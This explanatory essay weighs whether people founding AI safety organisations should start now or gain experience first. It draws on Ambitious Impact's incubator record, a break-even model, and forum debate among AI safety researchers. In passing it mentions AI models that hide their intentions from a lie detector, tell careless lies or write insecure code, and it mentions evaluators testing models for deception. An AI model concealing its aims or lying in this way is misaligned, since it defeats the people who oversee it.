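# Founding an AI safety organisation early or gaining experience first

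## Charity Entrepreneurship's case for starting now

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and small nonprofits do a good part of the work. Some do technical research on how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Others evaluate models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or advise governments and companies on AI policy. Field-building organisations bring people into the field and train, connect or fund them.

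Someone who wants to start another such organisation can do so now, with the skills they have, or work in the field for some years first. Waiting would make them better prepared but leave the organisation less time to be useful.

People who argue over whether founders need "experience" often mean different things by the word. General work experience includes managing colleagues, keeping to a budget and finishing projects, which people learn in almost any job. Founding experience means having started and run an organisation in any field. Domain expertise means knowledge of the field the organisation works in, along with contacts and credibility there. Someone can have one kind without the others, so a machine-learning researcher who has published for ten years may never have hired anyone, and someone who has built two companies may not know which AI safety problems already have five teams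 working on them.

A long-standing case against waiting comes from Ambitious Impact (AIM), an incubator that helps people start organisations. AIM was formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, which is still the name of its main programme. AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, described its method in an interview for Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026). Most charities begin with a founder who has a cause, but AIM first researches which interventions do the most good per dollar, then recruits people to carry them out. Over eight weeks the recruits try out different ideas and co-founders, learn to budget and to read evidence on cost-effectiveness, and then pitch to a network of donors. Since 2018 AIM has helped launch more than 50 charities this way, mainly in global health and animal welfare. One of them, the Lead Exposure Elimination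 Project, helps governments get lead out of paint.

AIM has never run a round for AI safety. Joey Savoie, its co-founder and chief executive at the time, explained why in a reply to Yanni's *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023). He wrote that AIM did not expect to work on AI even with funding, which donors had offered many times. None of its staff ranked AI as their top cause, for reasons he described as close to "epistemic scepticism", roughly a doubt that anyone can know enough about such a problem to act on it well. The rounds AIM has announced for 2027 cover animal welfare, health systems, livelihoods and economic growth. Applying AIM's argument to AI safety therefore extends it to a field in which AIM has chosen not to work.

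### An earlier start and a better idea

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Should I Start a Charity Now Or Later?* (2020) argues that for most people the best time to found a charity is right now. Its main reason is counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much sooner something good happens because of a person's action. If a vaccination charity opens in 2027 and would otherwise have opened in 2030, its founder can take credit for three extra years of vaccinated children. The paper adds that some interventions depend on influencing a particular decision, and that the chance may pass before anyone takes it.

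This is reasonable, but it holds the organisation fixed and changes only its starting date. Speed-up measures what is lost by waiting, while the dispute is over whether a few years of experience would make the organisation likelier to work, or better at its work, by enough to justify the delay. The value of starting early also depends on who else would have founded the charity. If a stronger team would have opened the same charity a year later, the founder has gained one year of the charity's work but lost whatever that team would have done better in all the years after.

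AIM's next premise is that choosing the right intervention matters more than running it well. AIM compared an extremely competent charity that trains guide dogs with a moderately well-run one that pays for surgery for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. The surgery costs so much less than training a guide dog that the second charity probably does more good per dollar.

Effective altruists (people who use evidence to work out how to do the most good with their money or time) have long compared the cost of training guide dogs with that of preventing or curing blindness, and the estimated gap has shrunk. The philosopher Peter Singer said in a 2013 talk that training a guide dog and its owner cost about $40,000, while curing a person blind from trachoma cost $20 to $50, a ratio of at least 800 to one. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017)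 objected that surgery can only prevent blindness from trachoma, which is irreversible, and that one operation does not necessarily prevent one case. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2009) had estimated that it might take 6 to 20 successful operations to avert one case of blindness, and that on more pessimistic assumptions each case averted would cost well over $1,000. An infectious disease doctor replied to the fact-check that about $100 was a fair figure, since the surgery treats a late stage of the disease that often does lead to blindness. Singer conceded that he had misspoken. He suggested either dropping the example or using GiveWell's rough figure of $1,000 for reversing severe visual impairment by cataract surgery, which gives a ratio of 40 to one. By the time of *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023), effective altruists had mostly moved on to other comparisons, for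 which they could name a charity with strong evidence behind it.

A forty-to-one gap would still outweigh most differences in management, but guide dogs and eye surgery are an extreme pair, and a founder usually chooses among options within one field. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) is a better guide to that choice. It surveys every dataset that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, could find. In the large datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions looked roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the average one. 80,000 Hours estimated that the real gap is smaller, at about 3 to 10 times the average for interventions with measurable effects. It guessed that the spread is wider when unmeasurable interventions are included, and cautioned that the results may not apply to areas without data. AI safety is such an area, because organisations seldom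 get clear signals of whether their work helps.

AIM's own experience complicates the premise further. In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, AIM reported that founders are consistently the strongest predictor in its data of how well a charity does, and that the top fifth of its founders typically produce most of the impact. This seems to contradict the claim that the idea matters most, but both can be true. Every idea in AIM's data has already passed the same screening, so most of the remaining variation has to come from the people. AIM also argued there that the ingredients of success multiply, so a charity that gets nine of ten key decisions right will often still have little impact. On that view, a good idea makes skill in execution more valuable, because poor execution wastes more when the idea is better.

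So the case for starting now depends heavily on the incubator having chosen the idea. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that AIM's team has spent hundreds of hours finding promising interventions, that it rarely accepts applicants' own ideas, and that running a charity takes very different skills from research. A generalist founder, chosen for traits and general skills, can succeed there without domain expertise partly because the staff have supplied it. Someone who sets up an AI safety organisation without such staff has to find the idea too, and a large part of domain expertise is being able to tell a good research agenda from a fashionable one.

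AIM has begun to loosen this arrangement. Charity Entrepreneurship described philanthropy, the focus of one of its 2026 rounds, as a less-explored area. It still thought strong generalists could succeed there, but invited experienced people to bring their own ideas. In the animal round of February 2027, AIM will mostly give founders a problem instead of a finished plan, with three funded months afterwards to explore it. This is much closer to an AI safety founder's position. AIM's model for this approach is Aaron Boddy, who had hardly thought about shrimp before co-founding the Shrimp Welfare Project through the programme in 2021. But AIM's researchers are still sifting more than 100 problems before founders see a shortlist, and checking whether each has several plausible solutions worth testing.

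### What jobs teach, and what founders can hire

AIM's doubts about work experience go back to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Which jobs will best prepare you to become a charity entrepreneur?* (2018). AIM argued that founders tend to copy the organisations they have worked for, including the bad parts, so habits from a poorly run charity can leave a founder worse off than starting fresh. The 2020 article adds that most jobs are unlike founding. For example, handling operations at a large British charity does little to prepare someone to register an organisation in India and build it from nothing.

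In a 2018 talk at a conference in London, Savoie argued that how fast a founder learns matters more than the skills they start with. One founder might arrive with five of the hundred skills the job needs and another with nine, he said, but the second still has 91 to learn. He was also skeptical of degrees, saying that a doctorate in global health might include only a page or a paragraph on the text-message vaccination reminders that his own charity sent.

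Counting skills this way treats them as equally important, which they may not be. A founder can learn bookkeeping in a month, but an organisation that produces technical research can fail if its founder can't judge whether the research is any good, however fast they learn the other ninety skills. Savoie also objects mainly to narrow roles and formal study. When an audience member asked about advising young people to work in an effective organisation first, he agreed that this "helps a lot", even if the organisation's area isn't closely related. AIM's current advice to rejected applicants also favours gaining experience. It tells them to wait a full year and use it to take on leadership, gain relevant professional experience or study further. Its position is that experience is "helpful but not necessary", which is milder than the headline advice to start now.

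The 2020 article cites GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation, whose founders had no formal background in the field, as proof that outsiders can succeed. These cases show that domain expertise is not indispensable in global health, but they do not show how often people without it fail, and they do not address the other two kinds of experience. AIM is stricter about founding experience when someone wants to start an incubator. It first asks how many successful projects they have founded, and it doubts that its own programme would have been much use if its founders had not started several charities before. The same concern applies to an AI safety founder who plans a training programme or an incubator.

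AIM advises founders who lack a skill to hire someone who has it or consult an expert. Savoie found experts surprisingly willing to talk to an informed newcomer, and thought founders could easily build a network by working in the field. The exception was government contacts, which he considered hard to make, so he thought a charity that needs them should hire someone who already has them.

Relying on experts works well for accounting or legal work, because a founder can check credentials and the tasks are well defined. It works less well for judgements central to the organisation's work. A founder who cannot assess research must choose which expert to believe when two of them disagree, and has to persuade good researchers to join a team whose leader cannot follow their work. Savoie's exception applies to much of what an AI safety policy group does. AIM now accepts that some ideas need founders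 with domain experience, credibility and networks, and in 2026 it opened Charity Entrepreneurship's *Specialist Founder Track* for them.

AIM looks mostly for character in everyone else. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Who Is a Good Fit for a Career in Nonprofit Entrepreneurship?* lists projects that applicants have started themselves, readiness to change their minds on evidence, resilience, and a stronger desire for impact than for reputation. AIM warns in the same piece that people who stick to a single domain may be better suited to a focused role inside a charity than to founding one.

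### The risks of waiting, and how to wait well

The last premise is that waiting has its own risks. The 2018 article mentions value drift (gradually losing the commitments that made someone want to found a charity), changes in life circumstances, and the possibility that funding and mentoring may no longer be available later. In 2020 AIM again described the available funding as recent and liable to change.

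Value drift is plausible, but neither article reports how common it is. It may also affect people differently depending on whether they wait by working at an AI safety organisation, among colleagues with the same concerns, or by going into consulting. The worry that funding will be harder to get later has not been borne out in at least one of AIM's fields. AIM's *Why now might be the best time ever to start an animal charity* (2026) argues for starting now because money has become more plentiful, with one animal welfare fund having received more in six months than in the previous six years. A person who held off in 2018 would therefore have found more money later. AIM's article on incubators places the main funding gap in years two to five, when a typical charity needs about $2 million in total, compared with $150,000 in its first year, so founders who start early to get seed money can still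 run out two years later.

For those who do wait, AIM recommends a varied role at a small, well-run charity focused on measurable impact. Small teams give people responsibility early and feel more like a new organisation than large teams do. AIM considers working in the right cause a bonus, less important than the charity's size and focus. That ranking makes sense for learning how organisations run, but much less for gaining domain expertise.

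AIM still prefers quicker substitutes for a job, such as an internship of a few months, an incubation programme or conversations with founders. A 2019 post by Charity Entrepreneurship suggests finishing an unsupervised project of one to six months, practising making decisions deliberately, and spending about 300 hours reading about effective altruism. A person could do all of this within a year, which matters for the calculation below.

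### How much better must a later attempt be?

A simple model shows how much waiting must improve a founder's chance of success to justify the delay. The numbers are illustrative. Let *p* be the chance that an organisation succeeds if its founder starts now, and *q* the chance if the founder waits *d* years. Suppose a successful organisation produces the same benefit *b* each year until *H* years from today, and none after that. *H* might be short because a policy window closes, other people solve the problem, or AI develops so fast that the work comes too late.

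Founding now has an expected benefit of *p* × *H* × *b*. Waiting has an expected benefit of *q* × (*H* − *d*) × *b*, since the first *d* years are gone. Waiting therefore wins only if

*q* / *p* > *H* / (*H* − *d*).

With a three-year wait, the right-hand side is 1.43 when *H* is 10 and 2.5 when *H* is 5. Suppose the chance of success today is 20%, somewhat above the 15% in a calculation for a new health charity that Savoie quoted in 2018. The later attempt then needs the following chances of success to break even.

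| Useful years from today (*H*) | After waiting 1 year | After waiting 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 24% |
| 10 | 22% | 29% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |

In every row, a founder's chance of success has to rise only slightly to justify a year of preparation. Three years also require only a small rise if the problem will last for decades, as many problems in global health will, but they require a very large one if only five useful years remain. With *H* at 5, a founder who already has better than a 40% chance can't gain by waiting three years, because the chance would have to rise above 100%. The model also assumes that a new organisation does good from its first day. If it needs a year to get going, the ratio for a three-year wait with *H* at 5 becomes 4 divided by 1, and a 20% chance would have to rise to 80%.

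The model leaves out several things that favour waiting. Experience may improve the quality of a founder's work as well as the odds of success. If an experienced founder's success is worth one and a half times a novice's, the bar in the five-year case drops from 50% to 33%. Someone who spends the waiting years working at an AI safety organisation is also already contributing. Finally, the model counts failure as zero, but a failed project can do harm. About 19% of the US social programmes in the data that 80,000 Hours collected left people worse off, and a careless AI evaluator could do harm by declaring a dangerous model safe. If experience makes such harm less likely, waiting looks better than the table suggests.

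A failed first attempt can also favour starting early, because it gives the founder experience of founding and there may be time to try again. Suppose both founders can make a second attempt three years after a failed first one and, conservatively, that they learn nothing from the failure. With ten useful years, the bar for waiting rises only from 29% to about 32%. With five, it rises from 50% to 66%, because the founder who waited has no time for a second attempt.

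## Why some AI safety researchers say expertise should come first

The break-even calculation doesn't show how much a few years in the field would raise a founder's chances. In November 2025, several AI safety researchers argued that the increase would be large, in comments on a post calling for more founders.

In his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd argued that the field gives researchers more status, pay and access to advisers than it gives founders, so talented would-be founders take up research or go elsewhere. Kidd co-leads MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors. He declared an "obvious" conflict of interest as a founder himself, and described the post as a set of hot takes with less support than he would like.

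Kidd wanted more founders mainly because each one may create jobs or training for dozens of people, while another researcher adds one person's work. He wanted the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years, which requires growth of roughly 33% to 78% a year. According to Kidd, the number of people who go on to do research was growing by about 25% a year, enough for a sixfold increase over the same period. Mentor applications to MATS were growing twice as fast, and applications from would-be researchers faster still. The copy of *AI safety undervalues founders* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives newer annual growth figures of 120% for mentor applications, 80% for applications from would-be researchers, and still 25% for research talent.

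These numbers suggest that the field has more willing people than positions for them, but they are little evidence of who should create those positions. Kidd named Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes and six others as successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, and took this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige. We would also expect this pattern if people who understand the research make better founders.

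### The judgements a founder has to make

Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies the inner workings of AI models, replied that founding well in AI safety is very hard, and that he generally recommends it only to people with some experience in the field. He argues that a founder must constantly judge which work is best, mostly with nobody to defer to, whereas a new employee facing such questions can defer to a mentor. A founder who judges wrongly often gets no clear sign of it. These questions are very hard, and a founder who can't answer them well has a good chance of ending up with a mediocre organisation.

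A new team's mistake could go unnoticed while the team appears to be succeeding. Suppose the team builds a lie detector for AI models, and it works on the models and lies they try it on. They may be unable to test for years whether it would work on a more capable model that is trying to hide something. Meanwhile, a conference accepts their paper, a donor renews their grant and the staff are busy. Someone who knew the field might have doubted the approach in the first week.

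Kidd answered that founding, like research, is best learned by doing. He is right about much of the job, since a founder soon finds out if nobody applies for a vacancy or donors turn down a pitch, and can do better next time. But people learn by doing only where they can see how their last attempt went, and Nanda argues that founders often can't see how their choice of research turned out.

That same point is also a problem for Nanda's argument. If people in the field seldom find out which work was worth doing, then years spent in it may not teach good judgement either. Employees do get criticism from people who have thought about the problem for longer, and they learn smaller lessons from failed experiments. This is worth having, but it is weaker training than a surgeon gets from seeing which patients recover. Someone with six years in AI safety may therefore not choose problems much better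 than someone with two.

Kidd also offered Nanda himself as a counterexample. He recalled that when he first approached Nanda about mentoring at MATS, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, no significant experience of mentoring or field-building. Kidd now counts him among the field's most impactful researchers and mentors, and said he would take the same risk again. The example shows that someone with a short record can be very capable, but one success picked out afterwards doesn't show how such risks usually turn out. Nanda was also joining a programme that other people ran, rather than founding one.

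### Which organisations need an expert

Nanda applied his advice most strongly to research organisations, including those that work within an established agenda. He thought most attempts to found organisations in interpretability, his own area, were doomed. He thought field-building was "a bit less dicey", but still wanted founders there to have strong connections in the community and a sense of what will work.

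Nanda made an exception for people without much AI safety expertise who found an organisation with someone who has it. He struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder. Another commenter asked whether Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had started with anyone like that. One person pointed to its chief operating officer, who joined soon after the start, but another objected that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety. The field is so young that "highly experienced" may mean only a few years of work. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* notes that relatively few people have five or more years of direct AI safety work.

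A generalist founder might find an expert co-founder in months, whereas acquiring the same expertise would take years. Unlike an outside adviser, a co-founder takes part in every decision and can object before the organisation commits itself. But the generalist still has to choose that person well without being able to judge their research.

Kidd and his critics agreed more than the post's title suggests. One commenter insisted that founders should deeply understand their area, and that being good at founding wasn't enough. Kidd said he completely agreed, and he thought strong researchers should found research organisations. But he maintained that not every great researcher would make a great founder, and that many useful organisations, in field-building, advocacy or product development, don't need founders with research skills. The founders of those organisations might do best by learning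 on the job.

The commenter replied that such organisations need understanding too, because an advocate has to know what to advocate and the arguments around it, and someone who doesn't understand the field shouldn't be building it. Kidd conceded that this was probably right, and that the best field-building organisations he knew of had founders who had done similar work before, often running effective altruism groups. He added that the bar "might be surprisingly low". They still disagreed about how much experience is enough for work outside research, and neither side had data on it.

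One story from the discussion suggests that field-building can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. A commenter had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping to recruit people at AI safety workshops. The participant he could most clearly say the workshops had influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later, that person quit their job to help make AI more capable at OpenAI, and they had stayed in that work. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But a programme can lead people into the wrong careers, and its organisers may count the result as a success for some time.

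### Organisations without a market

Kidd also replied that Nanda might be unusually good at spotting doomed interpretability organisations, but that nobody is infallible. He argued that a healthy startup scene has many small ventures, most of which will fail, and he expected this experimentation, with help from venture capital, to produce good research directions.

A company whose product customers don't want runs out of money, and its staff move on to something else. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, argued that AI safety lacks this discipline. A nonprofit can survive for as long as its donors believe in it, whether or not its work reduces any danger. Another commenter said that funders, AI companies and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area take the place of customers, and thought that AI companies had largely captured the prestige.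 If so, an organisation could have funding, prestige and the approval of AI companies and still be doing the wrong work.

Venture capital may not solve the problem. One critic replied that AI safety ideas that investors will fund are very hard to find, and that looking for them may lead to products that impress investors without making AI safer. Kidd answered, "Maybe so!" He named one for-profit company he liked, the interpretability firm Goodfire, and another he probably didn't like.

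Habryka thought many more people should start organisations. But since founders won't get corrective feedback from the market, he wanted them to have their own "internal feedback loop" and their own strategic map, so that they could tell from their understanding of the problem whether their work was going well. In his view, people acquire this by working on the core problems and publishing what they think, or by being mentored for a substantial period by someone who has done so. He had noticed that the founders of the best organisations wrote a lot, though he admitted that even this doesn't predict success very well.

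Habryka wrote that the default result of encouraging young people to start something in AI safety is a company that sells AI developers training environments with a vague connection to safety. A training environment is a set of simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. He guessed that such companies make matters worse, and was fairly confident that they don't make them much better.

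Kidd replied that he knew of only two companies of this kind that had come out of AI safety, against about 150 organisations that promote it. That is good evidence that such companies have not been the default so far. Habryka said that selling such environments had only very recently become so profitable, and offered to bet that many more companies would appear within a year or two. Someone else defended the environments, arguing that if training stopped models from telling careless lies and writing insecure code, developers could take the remaining cases more seriously as signs of bad intent. Habryka accepted that some environments might help, but expected most to be like an exercise in navigating Wikipedia, which a company could sell as a cure for false statements but which would just make the model more capable.

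Kidd's figure of 150 also assumes that those organisations promote safety, which is part of what Habryka doubts. Kidd had praised seven ventures that an incubator called Halcyon Futures helped to launch. Habryka was much more pessimistic about all of them and proposed a bet, with a small panel of trusted outsiders to decide the winner in five years. Both men know the field well, but neither suggested a way to test the seven organisations that would give an answer before 2030.

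They disagreed in the same way about MATS. Kidd said its standards had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka found it "very very obvious" that the typical participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. Kidd cited an acceptance rate that fell from 33% in the summer of 2022 to 4.3% three years later, along with better ratings from mentors, better job placements and higher scores on a coding test. Habryka replied that these mostly reflect skill in machine learning, while he cared about whether participants understood why AI might be dangerous. MATS has more data on its results than most AI safety organisations could expect to have, but the data did not settle whether it was improving, because Kidd and Habryka wanted different things from it. This is good evidence for the feedback-loop objection, which applies to experienced founders as well as new ones.

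### When there are few jobs to learn in

Advice to gain experience first assumes that someone will provide it. Marius Hobbhahn questioned that assumption in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He agreed that under most normal circumstances it is smarter to join an existing organisation, find a mentor and help it grow from within. But he thought the circumstances of 2023 were far from normal, though he warned that he was biased because he had just founded Apollo Research.

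His first reason was that AI safety organisations were turning away people who could have done the work. He guessed that there were twice as many capable people as places if he counted only those who could contribute within a month of being hired, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He argued that the field would therefore lose little from new organisations even if more than half of them failed, since many of their staff would otherwise have contributed nothing or worked on making AI more capable.

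He also thought time was short. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on making AI systems do what people intend, compared with 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo programme. To approach those numbers by the early 2030s, the field would have to grow tenfold every two years, and he doubted existing organisations could manage that. The comparison is loose, because most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran plants, but his argument holds as long as the field was much too small.

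Hobbhahn then addressed the objection that good research agendas and people to lead them were scarce. He replied that research leadership is hard but that people can learn it. He knew many people without that experience whom he would trust to run an agenda for a team of three to ten, and he expected them to make mistakes and grow into the role. He said a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. He suggested that two to five people try working together for six months and disband if it went badly.

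Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) who mainly funded technical AI safety research, responded that in the organisation's experience, seed funding for new organisations often led to complications that other grants didn't, particularly when the founders were younger and less experienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to study or change careers. She also said she was very uncertain about the policy and short of staff to assess proposals, so the caution was partly due to her team's workload.

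A first job still seems hard to get. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) looked at 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About 6%, or roughly four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. This is a small sample of publicly advertised jobs on one day, but John Teichman found a similar pattern when he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in late 2025. Even organisations with money to hire were short of senior people to supervise newcomers, so they took only those who needed little supervision. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, which outsiders lack. They also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it.

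This weakens the case for waiting, since someone who can't get a job in AI safety won't learn much by continuing to apply. But a shortage of supervisors is a poor reason for beginners to found research groups, because a group of beginners adds no supervisors. Hobbhahn answered that all senior people were once junior, and that new organisations give junior people somewhere to practise mentoring. That would help in a few years, if the groups lasted that long.

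Teichman heard that the scarcest skill was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Employers also complained that three-month fellowships are often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Founders have to be able to work independently, and completing one fellowship is weak evidence that someone can. Being turned down for jobs doesn't show much either, because employers have become so selective.

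People can also prepare through training programmes or work in other fields. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run AI safety organisations said which steps they thought best for building skills, and the programmes they mentioned most were BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship and MATS. The hiring managers BlueDot spoke to didn't insist on years in AI safety, and would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere from someone who had thought seriously about the risks. BlueDot has some interest in this conclusion because it offers a free 30-hour course that teaches the context, but employers have good reason to look outside a field with so few experienced people.

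A grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team argued in 2026 that many of the people the larger AI safety organisations were hiring had the ability to found a field-building organisation, or to join one early and help set its strategy, and would do more good that way. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was less sure how many had the ability, but thought those who did should strongly consider it. This is an argument against waiting too long, but it is consistent with Nanda's view, because anyone Redwood or Apollo would hire has already met much of his condition.

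### What AIM supplies and AI safety founders must find

Nanda's argument applies much less to a typical AIM charity. For example, AIM might match a founder with a plan to send parents text-message reminders about vaccinations. AIM's staff have already chosen the idea and remain available for advice. The founder can compare vaccination rates among families who got the messages and families who didn't. If there is no difference after a year or two, even a novice can see that something is wrong and change the programme or close it. Someone who starts an AI safety organisation usually has to choose the problem, find their own advisers and work without an agreed measure of success. So AIM's good experience with newcomers is compatible with Nanda's doubts about them.

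The contrast is a matter of degree. AIM also works in areas where results are harder to measure, such as philanthropy, and some AI safety work gives fairly quick answers. Hobbhahn noted that researchers already learn from experiments on current models. Testing can show whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but not whether publishing the result made anyone safer.

A newcomer could get closer to AIM's conditions by taking up a project that an experienced researcher has already specified, with that researcher as co-founder or close adviser. Copying a proven kind of organisation would also reduce the risk of a bad choice, but it would weaken the case for founding one. As one commenter told Kidd, founders add most when they take on a neglected problem, and incubators and rounds of feedback on a pitch may steer them towards starting yet another company that evaluates AI models. Founders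 need to know the field to spot a neglected problem that experts haven't already dropped for good reason.

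## What the records of incubators and founders show

AIM has run its programme since 2018. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, from September 2025, Savoie said that about a third of its charities become "field leading". He put the share at something like a tenth for charities that other founders in the effective altruism movement start, alone or through other incubators.

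He also said that AIM had at first overvalued domain experience and undervalued traits such as hard work. In line with what AIM has reported elsewhere, he said that a charity's co-founders are a better predictor of its results than its idea is. He described the best co-founders as good problem-solvers who persevere and care a great deal about impact. Asked to choose between a researcher with no entrepreneurial skills and an entrepreneur with no research skills, he chose the entrepreneur. He said that academics had "categorically struggled" in the programme while entrepreneurs had done very well, and pointed out that AIM's staff have usually done the research already.

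These answers favour novices less than they seem to. An entrepreneur has founding experience, and Savoie compared the programme to a PhD, best suited to someone who has worked directly on impact for a long time.

The success rate is also hard to interpret. Savoie didn't define "field leading" or say who decides which charities qualify. AIM looks for neglected ideas, and the first charity to work on a problem leads its field by default. Savoie granted that AIM's reputation accounts for part of the gap, since some funders prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere, and he thought talented job applicants do too. He said that, if anything, AIM's charities may be "a bit too advantaged".

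Even if AIM does triple a charity's chances, a founder can learn little from that about whether to gain experience first. The comparison is between AIM's charities and other charities, and both groups presumably include experienced and inexperienced founders. It measures the combined value of AIM's ideas, co-founder matching, training, money and name.

### How selection can hide the value of experience

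Savoie's remark about domain experience compares founders with each other, but only those AIM admitted. This can produce selection bias, a misleading pattern caused by how people got into the group.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an incubator, and half of them have experience in the field. In each half, one person in ten has exceptional drive. Experience and exceptional drive each add ten percentage points to anyone's chance of success. The incubator admits everyone with at least a 20% chance.

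| Applicants | Number | Chance of success | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither experience nor exceptional drive | 450 | 10% | No |
| Experience only | 450 | 20% | Yes |
| Exceptional drive only | 50 | 20% | Yes |
| Both | 50 | 30% | Yes |

Among the people the incubator admits, those with experience have an average 21% chance of success, and those without have a 20% chance. Staff who looked only at their own participants would conclude that experience hardly matters, although it doubles an ordinary applicant's chances. They would miss this because they had admitted inexperienced applicants only if they had exceptional drive.

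Nobody outside AIM can tell how strong this effect is in its data, but AIM selects heavily for character. Its 2020 claim that experience is only weakly linked to success has the same problem. Selection might even explain some of the academics' trouble. If AIM admitted a few for impressive research despite weaker signs of drive, they would do worse than other participants even if an academic background did no harm.

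AIM's record should therefore reassure an inexperienced person whom AIM has accepted, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who starts an AI safety organisation without having to convince anyone that they are exceptional.

### The Center for Effective Aid Policy

The Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP) tried to persuade governments to spend their foreign aid more cost-effectively. It came out of AIM's programme in October 2022 with $160,000, and neither of its two founders had worked in international development. One of them described what happened next in *Center for Effective Aid Policy has shut down* (2024).

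A month after getting their money, the founders saw that Sweden's new government was likely to cut aid. They spent two hectic weeks urging voters to write to a party that had promised not to cut aid, but the campaign was too small and too late, and the government went ahead with the cut. They then tried many things in several countries and got little response from officials. They had trouble writing credible reports, partly because they were still learning the field's acronyms.

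Their access improved as they got to know more people. They presented their ideas at the British Treasury, which the founder put down to "monumental luck", and moderated a debate between Danish members of parliament. In their best month they had meetings in the parliaments of three countries. A little over a year after they started, two Dutch parties promised in their election programmes to send a larger share of aid to the least developed countries.

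But the meetings with senior people led to nothing further. Many of these people doubted that aid should follow the results of randomised trials, and those who agreed had little freedom to act. Plans CEAP made with them repeatedly came to nothing. The charity closed in May 2024.

The founder thought inexperience had done real damage. Someone who lobbies on aid as a whole has to be credible on everything from schooling to democracy, which is harder than mastering a single topic such as tobacco control. He had also put off asking basic questions because he was afraid of looking stupid. One of CEAP's proposals was cash benchmarking, or checking whether an aid programme does more good than giving people the same money in cash. He believed he would have learned much sooner how hard this is to put into practice if he had asked. He thought a pair of founders with at least one senior person from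 the field would have significantly better odds.

He hesitated, though, to blame the failure on any single cause. Governments had already committed much of their aid budgets, and hundreds of organisations were competing for the rest. CEAP's mission was too vague. He lost motivation and put off writing emails, and his co-founder left after having a child. CEAP's political adviser in the Netherlands still believed that more time and better execution could have produced results. One commenter suspected that better credentials would have got the founders more meetings but wouldn't have helped them persuade more people.

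CEAP's founders could see that they were failing because their meetings produced no parliamentary motions or pilot projects, and they stopped within 20 months. An AI safety policy group would also notice if politicians weren't listening, but it would find it harder to tell whether a law it had helped to pass made anyone safer.

### Ideas that AIM reserves for specialists

In *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* (2026), AIM offered to help start another aid advocacy charity, but only with a founder who had spent years in or near a government aid agency. It had identified at least ten promising countries, including Japan and Spain. It estimated that a single early policy win could save a year of healthy life for every $60 to $314 spent.

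AIM wrote that CEAP's "post-mortem was clear" and that the founders had found persuasion extremely difficult because they were outsiders with no relationships inside the agencies. AIM's explanation is more confident than the founder's own account, which gives inexperience as one of several causes. Choosing a specialist next time is sensible on either account. But a specialist would still face many competitors and budgets that are already committed, and one closure can't show how much better they would do.

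The other idea AIM reserved for specialists was a charity that would press governments and food companies to cut the salt in processed food. AIM estimated that in Indonesia this could save a year of healthy life for about $1, among the most impressive figures it had ever modelled. It had offered the idea in five consecutive rounds without finding the right founders. It called this "a profile problem" and thought someone who first heard of salt policy during the programme was unlikely to build the charity.

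That may be right, but no generalist tried to run the charity and failed. The five rounds show that AIM couldn't find a pair who both wanted the idea and seemed right for it, perhaps because few people are already passionate about salt policy. Salt is also a single, narrow topic, the sort that CEAP's founder considered easier for newcomers to learn.

When a commenter asked who would work with the specialists, Ambitious Impact (AIM) replied that it would most likely match each one with a generalist, though it was open to a single founder or two specialists. Nanda had also allowed for pairing a specialist with a generalist in AI safety. AIM still gives most of its ideas to generalists, and the two exceptions depend on persuading officials, as much AI policy work does.

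### Founding to Give

AIM has also come to favour specialisation for some companies. In 2024 it launched Founding to Give, a programme for people starting for-profit companies, who pledged to donate half of what they made from selling them. Over two rounds AIM received more than 3,000 applications, chose 38 founders and launched 24 startups. Many of the founders had started companies before and had either substantial technical expertise or a record of raising a lot of money. In June 2026 AIM announced that it would not run another round for now, because it wanted to concentrate on nonprofits and because the best versions of the programme would need different skills and connections.

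AIM had become more optimistic about companies that do good directly through what they sell. It found most of the promising ideas in a handful of industries, including biotech, health and climate, so it thought the best format would be an incubator confined to one area, such as healthcare in India. Participants would be easier to match as co-founders, and staff could build stronger connections with customers, advisers and investors. AIM was looking for people with both domain expertise and founding experience to run such incubators. An incubator only for AI safety organisations would have similar advantages.

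For founders who mainly want to make money to give away, AIM instead favoured a large programme in San Francisco that would launch hundreds of companies a year.

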